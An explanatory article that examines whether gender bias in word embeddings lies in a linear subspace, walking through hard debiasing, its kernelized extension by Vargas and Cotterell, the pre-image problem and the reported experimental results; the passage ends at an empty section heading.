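# Testing the linear subspace hypothesis for gender bias in word embeddings

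## What is the linear subspace hypothesis, and why does hard debiasing need it?

The linear subspace hypothesis is that a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin) can represent gender bias in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that language software uses to stand for words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) relied on this idea in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which introduced hard debiasing, a method that reduces gender stereotypes in an embedding by deleting a direction from its vectors. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named and tested this assumption in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*.

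### Word vectors and the homemaker analogy

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a program learns from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with an embedding that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. It has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, and for most experiments they kept 26,377 common lower-case ones. Words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

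$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, as in the 2016 work, cosine similarity is just the inner product.

Differences between vectors carry meaning too. The vector for man minus the vector for woman roughly equals king minus queen, so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by computing king − man + woman and finding the nearest word. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with homemaker.

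That famous example is weak evidence of bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) argued that the way researchers implemented and used analogies had distorted the picture of bias in embeddings. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) examined the homemaker case. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the starting word only a little. The standard solver cannot return any of its three input words, so it tends to return a close neighbour of "computer programmer", such as "homemaker", which has a cosine similarity of 0.50 to it. The same procedure completes "man is to apple as woman is to x" with "apples".

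Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence of bias beyond that analogy. They projected occupation words onto the difference she − he, and the words' positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. The occupations' positions in the word2vec embedding also correlated at 0.81 with their positions in an embedding that a different algorithm, GloVe, had learned from web pages.

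Queen is female by definition, and an embedding that lost this would be worse, whereas nurse is female only by stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues called words like queen gender-specific and all others gender-neutral, and they wanted to change only the associations of the neutral words. They listed 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and their own judgment, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 across the full vocabulary. They acknowledged that the choice of words is partly subjective.

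### Hard debiasing, step by step

The method starts from pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called defining sets. They used ten: three pairs of pronouns (he and she, his and her, himself and herself), two of family words (father and mother, son and daughter), four of general terms (man and woman, boy and girl, guy and gal, male and female) and one of first names (John and Mary). The method pools these pairs because their difference vectors are not parallel, so no single pair is enough. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, particular pairs have associations of their own, and finite text adds noise. The choice of pair matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of 320 professions kept the same male or female lean under all ten pairs.

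For each defining set $D_n$, with mean vector $\mu_n$, the method takes each word's deviation from the mean and adds up the outer products:

$$C=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|D_n|}\sum_{w\in D_n}(w-\mu_n)(w-\mu_n)^\top .$$

The top $k$ eigenvectors of $C$, written $b_1,\dots,b_k$, span the bias subspace $B$. Bolukbasi and colleagues took $k=1$ for gender, so $B$ is a line. The part of a word vector $w$ that lies in $B$ is its projection, $w_B=\sum_j (w\cdot b_j)\,b_j$.

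The *neutralize* step removes that part from every gender-neutral word and rescales the remainder to length 1:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-w_B}{\|w-w_B\|}.$$

The *equalize* step then balances gendered pairs around the subspace. For a set of words $E$ with mean $\mu$, let $\nu=\mu-\mu_B$ be the part of the mean outside $B$. Each word in the set becomes

$$w\leftarrow \nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\|w_B-\mu_B\|}.$$

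The two words in a pair now have the same component outside $B$ and opposite components within it. Subtracting $\mu_B$ matters because both words can lie on the same side of the gender direction. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side, and without the subtraction they would end up with identical vectors.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, he = (0.6, 0.8), she = (−0.6, 0.8) and nurse = (−0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. The mean of he and she is (0, 0.8), and their deviations from it are (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). The only nonzero entry of $C$ is 0.36, in the top left corner, so $B$ is the first axis. Before debiasing, nurse has similarity 0.600 to he and 0.936 to she. Neutralizing sets the first coordinate of nurse to 0 and rescales (0, 0.96) to (0, 1), which has similarity 0.8 to both he and she.

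Equalizing changes nothing here, since he and she already mirror each other. Suppose instead that father = (0.28, 0.96) and mother = (−0.8, 0.6). The neutralized nurse would still be closer to father (0.96) than to mother (0.6). Equalizing moves the pair to about (0.63, 0.78) and (−0.63, 0.78), so both similarities become 0.78. Any neutralized word is equally similar to both words in an equalized pair, because it has no component in $B$ and the difference between the pair lies entirely in $B$. Its inner product with that difference is therefore zero.

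### Why the first step is principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. It subtracts the mean from the data, forms the covariance matrix and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Vargas and Cotterell proved that hard debiasing does the same thing to a particular data set, namely the $2N$ deviations of the paired words from their pair means. For a pair $(x,y)$ with difference $d=x-y$, the deviations are $d/2$ and $-d/2$. They cancel, so the whole data set has mean zero and $C$ is its covariance matrix up to a constant. Written in terms of the differences,

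$$C=\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n d_n^\top .$$

In one passage, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe running PCA on the ten difference vectors, but their code runs it on the twenty deviations, as does Responsibly, a Python library that reproduces the method. This discrepancy matters to anyone reimplementing the method, because standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs. The ten differences all run from he to she, so their mean is roughly the gender direction, and subtracting it would remove what PCA is supposed to find. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising debiasing methods, therefore omits the centring when it applies PCA to differences.

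The link to PCA matters because PCA has a well-known nonlinear extension, kernel PCA, which let Vargas and Cotterell build a nonlinear version of hard debiasing to compare with the original.

### The evidence for a single direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues justified $k=1$ by measuring the share of variance in the ten pair differences that each principal component explains. The first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. They compared this with ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws, where the shares decline slowly and evenly. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same embedding are consistent with this result. The ten difference vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, against 0.00 for differences between random words, and the first component of ten unit vectors with that mean similarity must explain roughly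 half the variance or more.

Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, using a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. Dev projected the whole vocabulary onto the ten-dimensional space spanned by ten gendered word pairs and computed the singular values, which measure the spread along each principal direction. The first value was almost twice the second, and the rest decreased gradually. When one word of each pair was gendered and the other random, the drop after the first value was smaller. With random word pairs or random vectors, there was no marked drop. Dev and Jeff Phillips had already reported in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) that there is "roughly one important gender direction".

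A more recent check is less clear-cut. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that the first component explained about 48% of the variance in pair differences, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. Removing the first component reduced direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projections on the gender direction, almost to zero in the GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. This result is nearly automatic, because direct bias is measured along the direction that was removed. Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how strongly two groups of words associate with male and female words, fell more slowly and unevenly. Each further component removed also did more damage to the embedding's general structure.

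All of these comparisons are between flat subspaces, because PCA cannot return a curved one. They help determine whether a line is enough or a plane would be better. They also start from about two dozen openly gendered words, so extending the results to stereotypes requires the further assumption that the stereotype in "nurse" lies along the direction that separates "he" from "she".

Bolukbasi and colleagues again used analogies to test the finished method. A program searched pairs of fairly similar words for those whose difference runs parallel to she − he, and ten US crowd workers judged each of the top 150. A majority of the workers rated 19% of the analogies as stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after. The number of appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, stayed about the same, and scores on three standard benchmarks of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

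Much of the drop follows from how the method is constructed, so it is weaker support for removing a single direction than it appears. After the equalize step, the difference between she and he lies wholly inside $B$, while the difference between any two neutralized words lies wholly outside it. The cosine between these differences is therefore exactly zero, and sewing–carpentry, which nine of the ten workers had called a stereotype, can no longer score. The analogies that a majority still rated as stereotyped after debiasing include hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, and every one of them contains a word that the method had exempted as gender-specific. The ratings confirm that the method removes what it targets, but they provide little evidence about whether stereotype survives elsewhere in the vectors. For associations among neutral words, such as receptionist being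 closer to softball than to football, Bolukbasi and colleagues had only a few encouraging examples, and they noted that no ground truth existed to check against.

### The hypothesis and three ways to read it

Vargas and Cotterell state the hypothesis as follows: "Gender bias in word embeddings may be represented as a linear subspace." Hard debiasing needs something like this to be true because it removes bias only by projection, subtracting the component along the same fixed directions from every neutral word. If the direction of the bias changed gradually from one region of the vocabulary to another, removing one direction would debias some words and leave others biased.

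Vargas and Cotterell saw no reason to expect linearity in advance. It is a strong mathematical assumption, and gender bias is a complicated social phenomenon that need not satisfy it. However, embeddings do seem to store many relations as roughly constant offsets, which is why analogy arithmetic works as often as it does. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst also proved, in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, that for embedding models that implicitly factorise a matrix, subspace projection is under certain conditions equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. A linear method is therefore reasonable to try where those conditions hold.

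Taken literally, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the full 300-dimensional space is itself a linear subspace and contains the bias. The hypothesis is meaningful only if the subspace is small enough to remove without ruining the embedding, and only if we specify what removing it should achieve. That goal can be defined in at least three ways, each more demanding than the last.

The *comparative reading* of the hypothesis is that removing a linear subspace lowers bias scores as much as nonlinear removal does. This could be true even if both methods leave a lot of bias behind. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that hard debiasing does.

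The *linear-classifier reading* requires that, after the removal, no linear classifier can recover gender from the vectors better than a constant guess would. A linear classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, so this means that no weighted sum of a vector's coordinates still carries usable information about gender.

The *every-classifier reading* extends that to classifiers with curved boundaries. For example, if female-leaning words formed a ring around male-leaning ones, no straight line would separate the two groups, but a circle would.

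Both classifier readings depend on which words the classifier is given. Hard debiasing deliberately preserves the gender of queen and king, so a classifier's ability to tell them apart is not evidence of a flaw in the method. But if a classifier can still group nurse with the female-stereotyped words and architect with the male-stereotyped ones after both have been neutralized, some bias lay outside the subspace.

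## How can a nonlinear bias be removed from word vectors?

Hard debiasing deletes a linear subspace, so it has no good way to remove a bias that curves through the space, such as one shaped like a ring. Vargas and Cotterell mapped the word vectors into a space with more dimensions, where a curved pattern can become flat, and applied hard debiasing there. Because that space may have millions of dimensions, or infinitely many, they used kernels, which let the method work without writing out any vectors in it.

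### Kernels and feature spaces

Let Φ be a function that turns a vector into a longer list of numbers, called features. For a vector with two coordinates, one such function is

$$\Phi(x,y)=(x^2,\ \sqrt2\,xy,\ y^2).$$

The space that Φ maps into is called the feature space. The circle $x^2+y^2=r^2$ is curved in the original plane, but in the feature space its first and third coordinates add up to $r^2$, which is the equation of a plane. A plane in the feature space can therefore separate a ring of points from the points inside it.

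A kernel is a function of two vectors that equals the inner product of their features, $\kappa(w,z)=\langle\Phi(w),\Phi(z)\rangle$. For the map above, the kernel is $(w\cdot z)^2$. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) have inner product 5, so the kernel is 25. Computing the features first gives the same answer, since they are $(1, 2\sqrt2, 4)$ and $(9, 3\sqrt2, 1)$, and their inner product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

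The shortcut saves more computation as the feature space grows. For word vectors of 300 numbers, the kernel $(w\cdot z)^4$ corresponds to about 344 million features, but we can compute it by taking one ordinary inner product and raising it to the fourth power. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, an algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can run in the feature space if we replace each inner product with a kernel value. This substitution, called the "kernel trick", works only for functions that are inner products in some space. A function meets this condition exactly when, for every finite set of points, the matrix of its values between them has no negative eigenvalues.

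### Hard debiasing in the feature space

In *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) introduced kernel PCA, which performs PCA without needing the vectors themselves. Standard PCA uses the vectors to compute a covariance matrix with as many rows as the space has dimensions. Kernel PCA avoids this because every direction PCA finds with a nonzero eigenvalue is a weighted sum of the data points, and the weights depend only on kernel values.

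Standard kernel PCA subtracts the mean of all the data. Vargas and Cotterell subtracted the mean of each gendered pair instead, as hard debiasing does. List the $2N$ words of the defining sets as $w_1,\dots,w_{2N}$ and write $w_i'$ for the partner of $w_i$. The deviation of a word from its pair's mean in the feature space is

$$\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\Phi(w_i)-\Phi(w_i')\big).$$

Multiplying out the inner product of two deviations gives four kernel values:

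$$\tilde K_{ij}=\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle=\tfrac14\big[\kappa(w_i,w_j)-\kappa(w_i,w_j')-\kappa(w_i',w_j)+\kappa(w_i',w_j')\big].$$

The whole matrix is therefore $\tilde K=\tfrac14(K^{(11)}-K^{(12)}-K^{(12)\top}+K^{(22)})$, where $K^{(11)}$ compares the words with one another, $K^{(12)}$ compares the words with the partners, and $K^{(22)}$ compares the partners with one another. Vargas and Cotterell use a different constant in place of $\tfrac14$, which rescales the eigenvalues but does not change the directions.

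Now look for a bias direction of the form $V=\sum_i\alpha_i\delta_i$. Up to a constant, the covariance in the feature space is $\sum_j\delta_j\delta_j^\top$, and applying it to $V$ gives $\sum_j(\tilde K\alpha)_j\,\delta_j$. This equals $\lambda V$ whenever

$$\tilde K\alpha=\lambda\alpha .$$

With ten pairs, this means solving an eigenproblem for a 20 × 20 matrix, whatever the size of the feature space. The direction $V$ must also have length 1, which means scaling the weights so that $\lambda(\alpha\cdot\alpha)=1$. Schölkopf and colleagues state this condition, but Vargas and Cotterell leave it implicit, even though their formula for corrected similarity is wrong without it.

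The component of any word $w$ along the $k$-th direction is then

$$\beta_k(w)=\langle V_k,\Phi(w)\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\alpha_i^k\,\kappa(w_i,w).$$

The two deviations in a pair are exact opposites, so their weights are opposite too, and the partners no longer appear separately. $\beta_k(w)$ is therefore a weighted sum of $w$'s similarities to the gendered words, in which the two words of each pair have equal weights with opposite signs. Ten pairs give at most ten independent deviations, so the method can find at most ten bias directions, even in an infinite-dimensional space.

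### The corrected inner product

Neutralizing a word in the feature space means subtracting its components along the first $K$ bias directions:

$$\Phi_{\text{ntr}}(w)=\Phi(w)-\sum_{k=1}^K\beta_k(w)\,V_k .$$

Nobody can write this vector down if the space is infinite, but its inner product with another neutralized word is easy to compute. Multiplying out gives $\kappa(z,w)$, then two cross terms that each equal $-\sum_k\beta_k(z)\beta_k(w)$, and a last term $+\sum_k\beta_k(z)\beta_k(w)$, because the directions $V_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles. One cross term cancels the last term, leaving

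$$\tilde\kappa(z,w)=\kappa(z,w)-\sum_{k=1}^K\beta_k(z)\,\beta_k(w).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde\kappa(z,z)\,\tilde\kappa(w,w)}$ turns this into a corrected cosine similarity.

With the linear kernel, $\kappa(w,z)=w\cdot z$, the map Φ leaves the vectors unchanged. The deviations are the same as in the 2016 method, each $V_k$ is one of its directions $b_k$, and $\beta_k(w)$ is $w\cdot b_k$. The corrected inner product becomes $(z-z_B)\cdot(w-w_B)$, the inner product of the two vectors after subtracting their projections onto the bias subspace. The linear method is a special case of the kernel method, so changing only the kernel gives a fairly clean comparison between the two.

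### A four-word example

Suppose that two male words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two female words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and take all four male–female pairs as defining sets. Two of the difference vectors are horizontal and two are vertical, all with length 2. The matrix $C$ has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so linear PCA finds two equally strong directions. Removing both deletes the whole plane.

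The result of removing just one direction depends on which one the software returns, because every direction in the plane explains the same variance. If it returns the horizontal axis, each male word lands on a female word and the gender information is gone. If it returns the diagonal through (1, 1), both male words land on the origin while the female words stay where they were, so the two groups are still easy to tell apart.

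With the kernel $(w\cdot z)^2$, both male words have features $(1,\sqrt2,1)$ and both female words have $(1,-\sqrt2,1)$. Every pair differs only in the middle coordinate, so there is one bias direction. The method computes each word's component along it from kernel values alone. The 8 × 8 matrix $\tilde K$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, 16, and the weights are $1/(8\sqrt2)$ for male words and $-1/(8\sqrt2)$ for female words. The word (1, 1) has kernel value 4 with each male word and 0 with each female word. Each of the two male words appears in two pairs, so the component of (1, 1) is $\beta(1,1)=16/(8\sqrt2)=\sqrt2$. The other male word has the same component, and both female words have $-\sqrt2$.

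| Pair of words | Kernel value | Product of components | Corrected inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gender | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Different gender | 0 | −2 | 2 |

After the correction, every inner product among the four words is 2, including each word's product with itself, so the four words are identical. The correction preserves the differences between other words. For example, the words at (2, 0) and (0, 2) have no gender component, and their inner product is still 0. Deleting the plane would have erased these two words as well.

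This kernel suits the example unusually well because it cannot distinguish a vector from its opposite, so it merges the two male words before the debiasing starts. The kernel $(w\cdot z+1)^2$ can distinguish them, because its features also include $\sqrt2\,x$ and $\sqrt2\,y$. The strongest bias direction is still the $xy$ feature, but removing it leaves $x$ and $y$, whose product is 1 for the male words and −1 for the female words. A curved boundary in the feature space can therefore still separate the two groups, although a flat one cannot. Kernelized debiasing is linear removal in a bigger space, so it has the limits of linear removal there.

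### The kernels that Vargas and Cotterell tried

| Kernel | $\kappa(w,z)$ |
|---|---|
| Cosine | $w\cdot z\,/\,(\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert)$ |
| Gaussian, or radial basis function (RBF) | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2)$ |
| Sigmoid | $\tanh(\gamma\,w\cdot z+c_0)$ |
| Laplace | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert w-z\rVert_1)$ |
| Polynomial, up to degree 4 | $(\gamma\,w\cdot z+c_0)^d$ |
| Convex combination | weighted average of other kernels |

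They tried averaging three combinations of kernels: RBF and sigmoid; RBF, sigmoid and cosine; and RBF, sigmoid, cosine and Laplace. Averaging kernels is legitimate because a sum of kernels with non-negative weights is itself a kernel, as Hofmann and colleagues note. However, it is doubtful that the sigmoid is a kernel. By a criterion in the same review, a function of the inner product is a kernel in every space only if its power series has no negative coefficients, and the series for tanh has some. The sigmoid's matrix can therefore have negative eigenvalues, in which case no feature space corresponds to it.

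Some of these kernels can also be nearly linear. For vectors of length 1, the RBF kernel equals $e^{-2\gamma}e^{2\gamma\,w\cdot z}$, which is close to linear in $w\cdot z$ when $\gamma$ is small. At $\gamma=0.01$, the squared term in its series is at most 1% of the linear term. Centring the pairs cancels the constant, so the method finds nearly the same directions as linear PCA. The sigmoid kernel behaves the same way. The Laplace kernel does not, even for small $\gamma$, because it depends on the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which is not a function of the inner product.

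### A similarity measure in place of new vectors

Hard debiasing produces a new table of word vectors that any program can use, whereas the kernel version produces only a rule for computing the corrected similarity of two words. This rule is enough to find a word's nearest neighbours, compute a WEAT score, or use a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can work from inner products or distances alone. A neural network that expects a vector as its input cannot use the rule. For a fixed vocabulary, one could construct vectors that reproduce all the corrected similarities, but they might need as many coordinates as there are words.

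Vargas and Cotterell derived a version of the equalize step for the feature space and proved that a neutralized word is equally similar to every member of an equalized set. But a program using this step would have to switch between three formulas, depending on whether it was comparing two neutral words, two equalized words or one of each. They dropped the step and neutralized every word instead, because they had found that equalizing was no better than this in the linear method.

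That choice is simpler and needs no list of gender-specific words. But it removes the gender component from "queen" and "king" as well as from "nurse", whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept it in "queen" and "king". And without the equalize step, a neutralized "nurse" can remain closer to "father" than to "mother".

### The pre-image problem

Getting ordinary word vectors back requires finding a pre-image, which is a vector $z$ whose features $\Phi(z)$ match the neutralized point. Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* that a pre-image may not exist and need not be unique. With an RBF kernel, for example, the feature space contains all weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps, but only single bumps have pre-images. The usual fallback is to choose the $z$ whose features are closest to the neutralized point.

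The four-word example shows both difficulties. With the kernel $(w\cdot z)^2$, the neutralized point is (1, 0, 1). An exact pre-image would need $x^2=1$, $y^2=1$ and $xy=0$, which is impossible. The squared distance from $\Phi(x,y)$ to the target is $(x^2+y^2-1)^2+1$, so every point on the unit circle is an equally good approximation.

Searching for the closest point numerically is slow and can get stuck in a local optimum. Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf, in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, instead used regression to learn the map from features back to vectors. Training examples are easy to get, because any vector $x$ is a pre-image of its own features. A typical use is removing noise from images, where the training images are examples of the desired output. Kernel PCA keeps the leading components, which should contain the picture, and discards the rest as noise.

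Debiasing instead discards the leading components and keeps the remainder. There are no training examples for the remainder, since nobody knows what the vector of a gender-free "nurse" should be. Bakır and colleagues warn that their method can fail on points far from its training data.

Vargas and Cotterell's way round this was to assume that the map back is additive, so that a word's vector is the sum of one part recovered from its bias components and another recovered from the remainder. The whole vector is known, because it is simply $w$. It is therefore enough to learn the map $\Gamma^\top$ for the bias part, using Bakır and colleagues' regression, and subtract:

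$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\Gamma^\top\big(P_K\Phi(w)\big),$$

where $P_K\Phi(w)=\sum_k\beta_k(w)V_k$. In effect, the regression predicts each word's vector from its bias components, and the new vector is whatever the prediction misses.

In *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, N'konzi and Klus (2026) supported the additive assumption by proving that for most standard kernels a vector splits exactly into a part from the chosen components and a remainder, with an explicit formula for each. Their formula also agrees with ordinary PCA when the kernel is linear, which they say is not true of Bakır and colleagues' method. They tested their formula on synthetic data and images. The older method did poorly on two nested circles, mapping points from one onto the other, but had the lowest error on clean images of handwritten digits with RBF and polynomial kernels.

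An exact split does not guarantee that the new vectors are free of bias. Applied to gendered pairs, N'konzi and Klus's formula would subtract $\sum_k\beta_k(w)\,u_k$, where $u_k=\sum_i\alpha_i^k w_i$. The amount subtracted varies nonlinearly from word to word, but the directions $u_k$ are fixed, as in hard debiasing. In the four-word example with the kernel $(w\cdot z+1)^2$, the strongest bias direction has $u=0$ because the male words cancel each other and so do the female words, so the formula subtracts nothing. Regression fitted to the same four words also fails, because the two male words share one bias component but lie at opposite points, which makes the origin the best prediction for both. Both methods therefore leave the words and their gender bias unchanged, even though the corrected inner product had removed the $xy$ feature. Vargas and Cotterell used the corrected inner product,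 not recovered vectors, in their experiments unless they stated otherwise.

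## What did the experiments find, and what can they show?

Vargas and Cotterell compared linear and kernelized debiasing on the Google News word2vec embedding and on a GloVe embedding, and found little difference between the two methods. They took two of their tests from a 2019 paper that had found that much bias remained after hard debiasing.

### What hard debiasing leaves behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that hard debiasing mostly hides gender bias. The method makes "nurse" equally similar to "he" and "she", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because deleting one direction barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. To measure this, they excluded words such as "mother" and "queen" and labelled the rest male or female by their projection on he − she in the original embedding.

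They clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words with k-means, which groups nearby points without using labels. The two clusters matched the gender labels with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% after. They then took the 5,000 most biased words, half from each gender, and trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them, using an RBF kernel so that it could draw curved boundaries. It predicted the labels of the other 4,000 with 98.25% accuracy before debiasing and 88.88% after, compared with 50% for random guessing.

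Some of this accuracy probably comes from words sharing a topic. The words with a male label include "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", and moving these apart would also damage what the embedding captures about sport. Gonen and Goldberg would reply that such clusters are the main danger, because a program that screens résumés could learn to favour men from stereotypically male words even if the résumés never included "he" or "she".

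### Word association scores

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced WEAT, which adapts a psychological test of human bias to word embeddings. It compares two groups of target words, $X$ and $Y$, by their similarity to two groups of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In the career–family contrast, $X$ contains words such as "executive" and "salary", $Y$ contains words such as "home" and "wedding", and $A$ and $B$ are male and female first names. The association of a single word is

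$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

and the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

With groups of equal size, $d$ lies between −2 and 2. A positive value means the career words lean male relative to the family words. The p-value is the share of all splits of the target words into equal halves that give a larger difference than the real split.

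Vargas and Cotterell obtained the effect sizes below. A dagger marks a p-value under 0.05.

| Embedding and contrast | Original | Linear PCA | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, career–family | 1.622† | 1.327† | 1.321† | 1.319† | 1.311† |
| word2vec, maths–arts | 0.998† | −0.540 | −0.755 | −0.754 | −0.024 |
| word2vec, science–arts | 1.159† | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 1.110† |
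| GloVe, career–family | 1.749† | 1.160† | 1.166† | 1.165† | 1.443† |
| GloVe, maths–arts | 1.162† | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.999† |
| GloVe, science–arts | 1.281† | −1.074 | −1.114 | −1.112 | −0.522 |

The career–family association survived every method, perhaps because of the choice of attribute words. The original maths and science contrasts use openly gendered words such as "girl" and "her", the kind that debiasing methods start from. When Gonen and Goldberg replaced these with first names, all three contrasts were still significant after hard debiasing, although science–arts only barely (p = 0.047). The scores that fell may therefore be weak evidence about bias elsewhere in the vocabulary. As *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out, WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that none does.

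*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a negative effect size means the association has reversed, and that the reversal is significant if the one-sided p-value is above 0.95. Linear debiasing took the GloVe science–arts score from 1.281 to −1.074 (p = 0.985), so science words went from leaning male relative to arts words to leaning female almost as strongly. Kaneko and Bollegala's *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) also reports negative scores after hard debiasing, using a different GloVe embedding. The maths–arts score went from 0.49 to −0.40 and the science–arts score from 1.22 to −0.11.

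A lower score is therefore better only down to zero. Vargas and Cotterell treated higher scores as more biased and wrote that the linear method had the smaller effect size in most cases. The linear method's score was closer to zero than the nonlinear kernels' scores in 9 of the table's 18 comparisons, which still fits their broader point that the nonlinear kernels brought no consistent gain.

### Neighbours, classifiers and word similarity

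The professions test, also from Gonen and Goldberg, measures bias through a word's neighbours. For each profession, Vargas and Cotterell found the 100 nearest words by corrected cosine similarity and counted how many had a male label. They then correlated this count with the profession's original bias, its cosine similarity to he − she before debiasing. A high correlation means that professions with a stronger male bias before debiasing still tend to have more male-labelled neighbours afterwards.

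They also repeated the classifier test with the same split of 1,000 training and 4,000 test words, running the support vector machine in the feature space with the corrected inner product.

To check that debiasing had not ruined the embeddings, they used SimLex-999 (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), a set of 999 word pairs. For that dataset, 500 paid English speakers rated how similar the words in each pair were, not how strongly they were associated, so "coffee" and "cup" should have a low rating. An embedding's score is the rank correlation between its similarities for the pairs and the human ratings.

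| Method | Professions correlation, word2vec | Professions correlation, GloVe | Classifier accuracy, word2vec | Classifier accuracy, GloVe | SimLex-999 correlation, word2vec | SimLex-999 correlation, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.740 | 0.758 | 97.4% | 97.8% | 0.121 | 0.302 |
| Linear PCA | 0.675 | 0.675 | 70.2% | 75.7% | 0.119 | 0.298 |
| RBF | 0.678 | 0.681 | 71.6% | 75.4% | 0.118 | 0.298 |
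| Sigmoid | 0.675 | 0.680 | 71.5% | 75.3% | 0.118 | 0.298 |
| Laplace | 0.708 | 0.715 | 72.0% | 91.4% | 0.118 | 0.305 |

The linear, RBF and sigmoid methods gave very similar results on all three tests. With 4,000 test words, the standard error of a classifier accuracy near 70% is about 0.7 percentage points, so the gaps of 1.4 points or less between these methods mean little. The Laplace kernel did worse on the professions test, and on GloVe it left the classifier almost as accurate as before debiasing.

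The SimLex-999 scores barely changed after debiasing, but the word2vec score was suspiciously low beforehand. It was 0.121, whereas Kaneko and Bollegala measured 0.447 for the same embedding without debiasing. The vectors were probably fine, because the professions and classifier scores before debiasing are close to those Gonen and Goldberg reported. The discrepancy more likely comes from how one of the teams ran the similarity test. A score that starts near zero has little room to fall, so the word2vec result is weak evidence that debiasing preserved the embedding's quality.

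### Equal scores have more than one explanation

Vargas and Cotterell concluded that "gender bias is in fact well captured by a linear subspace". They added that their results apply only to their kernelized method, and that another nonlinear version of hard debiasing might behave differently. In a follow-up, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), they and their co-authors described the finding more narrowly, saying that the kernel version did not improve on the linear one.

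Two methods can score equally well because the bias is linear and both remove it, or because both miss the same part of it, so equal scores alone do not establish that the bias is linear. The classifier's accuracy of 70% to 76% shows that both methods missed something, since guessing would achieve 50% and sampling error cannot explain the gap. Both methods also define gender using the same few pairs of openly gendered words, so both can miss bias that those pairs do not capture.

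The leftover bias could still be linear. A nonlinear classifier can also learn nearly linear boundaries, so it may have used linear directions that PCA on the gendered pairs did not find. Distinguishing linear from nonlinear bias requires training both kinds of classifier on the same debiased vectors, as the 2022 follow-up did.

The tests also define bias in a linear way. The professions and classifier tests label words by their projection on he − she. For vectors of length 1, the WEAT association is a projection too:

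$$s(w,A,B)=w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean vectors of the two attribute groups. Suppose that female-stereotyped words formed a ring around male-stereotyped ones. The two groups could then have the same average projection on every direction, so WEAT would report no bias in the original embedding, and the he − she labels would not match the stereotypes. These tests can measure how much of a linearly defined bias survives debiasing, but they could miss a bias that was never linear.

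### Were the kernels really nonlinear?

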